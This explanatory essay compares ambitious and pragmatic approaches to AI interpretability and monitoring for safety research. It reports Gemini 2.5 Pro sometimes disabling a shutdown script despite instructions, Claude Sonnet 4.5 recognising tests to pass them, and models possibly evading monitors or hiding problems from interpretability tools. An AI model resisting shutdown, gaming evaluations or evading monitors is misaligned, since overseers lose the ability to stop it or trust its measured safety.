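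Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, is closely associated with the hope of checking a whole model. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 account, says he wanted developers to examine a model with every available tool before deploying it. If it had learned something dangerous, they could discard it and train another. The account says this depends on the model not actively trying to deceive the tools. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) describes superposition as the challenge researchers must overcome before pursuing their larger aspirations.

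### The case for ambition

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on large dictionaries and weight-sparse models, defends the goal of full understanding in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each value helps a little, but the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when two explanations of a model's behaviour predict the same outputs, for example when a model might be cooperating only until it has a chance to do otherwise.

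Gao's second reason is that developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working on future systems. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until the error disappears can't tell when the error will come back. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods are certain to fail at some point, and that their users are hoping the methods last long enough.

Gao argues that ambitious research can measure its progress with strict tests that already exist, even though nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. One test is whether a model still works when it runs on activations predicted from written explanations of its features, which his team tried with GPT-2 small. Another is causal scrubbing. If an explanation implies that some difference between two texts doesn't matter to part of the model, researchers replace that part's activations on one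 text with those from the other and check whether the output stays the same.

Gao writes that every existing method scores zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions for now and move to stricter ones as their methods improve. He thinks this discourages people, because passing a stricter test may look no more impressive than older results.

Gao's main example of progress is the weight-sparse models. The 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. The sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a slightly harder test. In the older experiment, researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences, so the rest of the model could still supply information common to those sentences. The sparse-circuit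 experiment used the average over all kinds of training text.

Gao admits that the comparison is awkward, since his team trained new models to be simple instead of explaining an existing one. Randomly chosen parts of the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than the parts in the published circuits. He next aims to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, from which researchers might learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but thinks the benefits would be large enough to justify trying.

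### The 2027 aim

Anthropic has a more modest goal than a complete description. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was aiming for "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses that users could exploit. He strongly expected such a scan to exist within 5 to 10 years, but he also thought that extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, possibly before the scan was ready.

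Amodei argues that we should look inside models because their behaviour is poor evidence about deception. He compares testing a model from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may get a useful answer but not one that anybody should rely on.

A scan that detects most problems doesn't have to describe the whole model, and Amodei says that each advance helps even if the job is unfinished. He counted over 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet and guessed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put coverage at about 3%. Excluding dead features lowers that to about 1%.

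By late 2026, the published methods were still far from reliably detecting most problems. Barez and colleagues write that these methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour and that the more detailed ones are too expensive for frontier models. AI agents that used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) found the cause of a planted problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Barez and colleagues cite research by Karvonen and others in which activation oracles and other current tools gave such agents no clear advantage. Progress towards detecting "most model problems" is also hard to measure, because nobody has a list of the problems a model could have.

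Amodei wants interpretability to serve as an independent check, like an exam that students haven't seen. If developers trained a model until its worrying internal readings disappeared, they might remove the problem, or they might teach the model to represent it in a way the tools can't read. He therefore advises against training production models on interpretability results. He also advises against checking the same model too often during development, because each decision based on a check lets some information about the check influence training.

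One reader of Gao's essay used this to argue for more ambitious interpretability. If developers keep adjusting a model until a partial tool stops giving a warning, they make it more likely that the cause will remain undetected. Developers who understood the cause could correct it directly. That understanding might also be harder to evade than a single warning signal, although nobody has tested this at the scale of a frontier model.

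### The pragmatic alternative

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once had the same ambitious goal and has largely given it up. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025), the team reports that it was disappointed by the progress of attempts at complete reverse-engineering, including its own. It gives several reasons why the goal still looks remote:

- Features may be in superposition across several layers as well as within one.
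- Dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing.
- Backup parts, like those in the Mary-and-John circuit, obscure what a disabled part did.
- Models now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and take part in long exchanges, so a single forward pass is a smaller share of what needs explaining.
- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete at the frontier.

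The team proposes starting from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Researchers would then choose a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem they can study in current models. They would try the simplest methods first, including ordinary prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

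The team thinks its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) went wrong when it spent much of 2024 trying to reduce their reconstruction error. Nobody could say what a smaller error would allow researchers to do, or how small it had to be. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected SAE classifiers to work better on unfamiliar prompts, but found that they didn't.

In another project, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems after being warned that the computer would shut down if it requested the next one. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers explained this behaviour without using any information about the model's activations. They read its written reasoning and found that it was giving the unfinished problems higher priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came before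 everything else, the model always complied.

This is good evidence about a model that wrote down its reasons, but it is less relevant to the case that worries Gao, where a model's words and behaviour both mislead. Nanda's team recognises a similar danger in proxy tasks. A lie detector could score perfectly on statements such as "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

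Some critics object to the emphasis on measurable tasks. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that skip the work of examining a model's internals, so research survives if it wins that comparison, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have achieved less if they had only pursued plans likely to produce results within ten years.

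In an appendix to the post, the team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, though team members disagree about how much. But the team thinks researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so one more researcher would usually do more good on a practical problem. It suggests reviewing exploratory projects after about two weeks. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and would judge it by what it lets people do.

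### Can anyone compress a language model?

Other critics, including Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubt that a complete explanation would be possible even with better tools. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte. If a paragraph could describe the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same things. An explanation short enough to understand would have to leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

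Hendrycks and Hiscott compare language models to the weather and the mind, which meteorologists and psychologists study without tracking every molecule or neuron. They want researchers to study patterns across many of a model's neurons, an approach they call representation engineering. In their view, this can make models more honest or harder to manipulate without a detailed account of how the models work.

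The argument is persuasive against explaining a whole model in one paragraph. It is consistent with modular addition, where the algorithm fits in a few lines and a short program can replace the network. But a complete description could be much longer than a paragraph, and it could rely on what readers already know or can look up. For example, "the model recalls the capital of any country" covers about 200 facts. However, it saves space by leaving out the capitals the model gets wrong, which someone looking for errors would need.

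No one has to hold the entire description in their head, either, because people could look up the relevant part when they had a question, as engineers consult the plans of a large building. A commenter on Gao's essay anticipated this reply and objected that to be certain of even one answer, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model could change it. That again requires understanding everything. The attempt to turn explanations into proofs ran into a similar difficulty with small unexplained effects, even in a one-layer model.

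The commenter added that if supporters of ambitious interpretability settle for answers that are only more reliable than those of other methods, their proposal is no longer very different from that of the pragmatists. This seems right about the near term, but the two sides would still disagree about how to spend the next ten years.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative also misses unusual cases, since a single direction for honesty leaves out much more detail than a circuit does. They mention that models often keep most of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, but by their own argument, similar overall behaviour is weak evidence about rare cases. One advantage of their approach is that they don't claim it will give a complete description.

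They also claim that interpretability has produced almost no returns. They list methods that once seemed promising, including maps of which parts of an image influenced a classifier. A 2020 study found that these maps hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay hosted by Stanford, disputes a similar claim. One of its examples is the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated sequences, which helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer. Such examples show that partial understanding can improve AI systems, but not that it makes them safer.

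### Noticing that something is unusual

A monitor can sometimes detect a problem without anyone knowing what the activations mean. Barez and colleagues describe anomaly-based monitoring, which records a model's activations during normal use and later flags activations that differ too much from the usual pattern.

Suppose two numbers in an activation nearly always rise and fall together, so (2, 2) and (−2, −2) are both common. A reading of (2, −2) would be very unusual, although each number is ordinary by itself. A monitor can flag that reading without a label for either number.

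The method depends on what counts as normal. If a model had a hidden goal throughout the recording, the activations related to that goal would be part of the baseline, so the monitor would not flag them. New but harmless requests could also set off alarms. If one in 1,000 normal conversations did so, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 1,000 false alarms to investigate daily. To tell these from real problems, someone would need to interpret the flagged activations, though these would be only a small fraction of all activations.

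Barez and colleagues list two further difficulties for monitoring a model's internals. A model may have millions of features to choose from, and it could learn to avoid whatever the monitor detects. Monitoring can also fail unnoticed, because a detector that doesn't work on slang or on another language raises no alert.

### Partial tools in practice

Audits of new models give the best evidence of what incomplete tools can do. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to 0%. According to Nanda's team, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

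Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations or subtracted from them. Subtracting the vector partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers knew very little about how the model recognised a test. Directions from SAEs worked no better than this simple one.

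Supporters of the pragmatic approach have good reason to cite this case, in which the intervention revealed a problem. The rise from 0% to 8% showed that the first figure was wrong, but 8% may not be the true rate either, because the intervention only partly worked and could have had side effects. If the rate had stayed at 0%, the researchers would not have known whether the model was safe or the vector had failed.

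Anthropic also used NLAs in 2026 to find Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness of being tested and the faulty data behind its Russian replies. Because NLAs confabulate and miss things, explanations that showed no problems would be much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

Tasks that resemble well-practised habits seemed to depend least on the J-space, which is another limitation of the J-lens. If training made a harmful behaviour similarly automatic, someone reading only the J-space might see no sign of it.

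Detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be useful if other methods fill in the gaps, according to Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team. This is far from a complete description, and its value depends on which concepts are missing. A monitor would probably catch a plan that uses detectable concepts and lasts for many tokens, because it would have many chances to detect them. More chances wouldn't help it catch a plan that used only concepts from the other 10%.

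The benefit of combining methods depends on how often they miss the same models. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a tool that reads activations misses 30%. If the failures are independent, the two together miss 6% (20% × 30%). If the tool misses every model that the tests miss, the two together still miss 20%. Estimating the overlap would require a varied collection of dangerous models, and researchers deliberately created most of those available.

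### Choosing between the approaches

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations, including pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. The other four involve studying how models develop during training, trying to predict and shape that development, training models to explain themselves, and automating the analysis. The table gives their assessment of the two in dispute here.

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
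|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Performance on proxy tasks | Whether explanations are accurate and predict the model's activity |
| Main tools | Steering vectors, probes, behavioural tests | Circuits, tested by increasingly strict standards |
| Expected time to impact | Short | Long |
| Ability to scale to large models | High | Low |
| Robustness to deception | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the "high" for robustness to deception describes what ambitious interpretability would offer if it succeeded. Barez and colleagues note that even careful explanations of small networks have needed correction, as happened twice between 2023 and 2025 with networks that learn operations similar to modular addition.

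If pragmatic methods fail in new conditions, developers may trust a system they shouldn't. For example, a steering vector that works on one set of examples often works less well on related tasks. But if developers waited for complete understanding before releasing anything, they would delay useful products and lose the chance to learn from ordinary use. Barez and colleagues report the argument that partial understanding, combined with strong behavioural safeguards, may already be enough for general AI services.

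They recommend pragmatic work for teams that need safety measures soon, and ambitious work for those who want to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour. No such guarantee is available for any frontier model. In the meantime, they ask researchers to state how much of the model they examined. For example, researchers who examined only the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores would report that they found no deception circuit among those parts, rather than that none exists.
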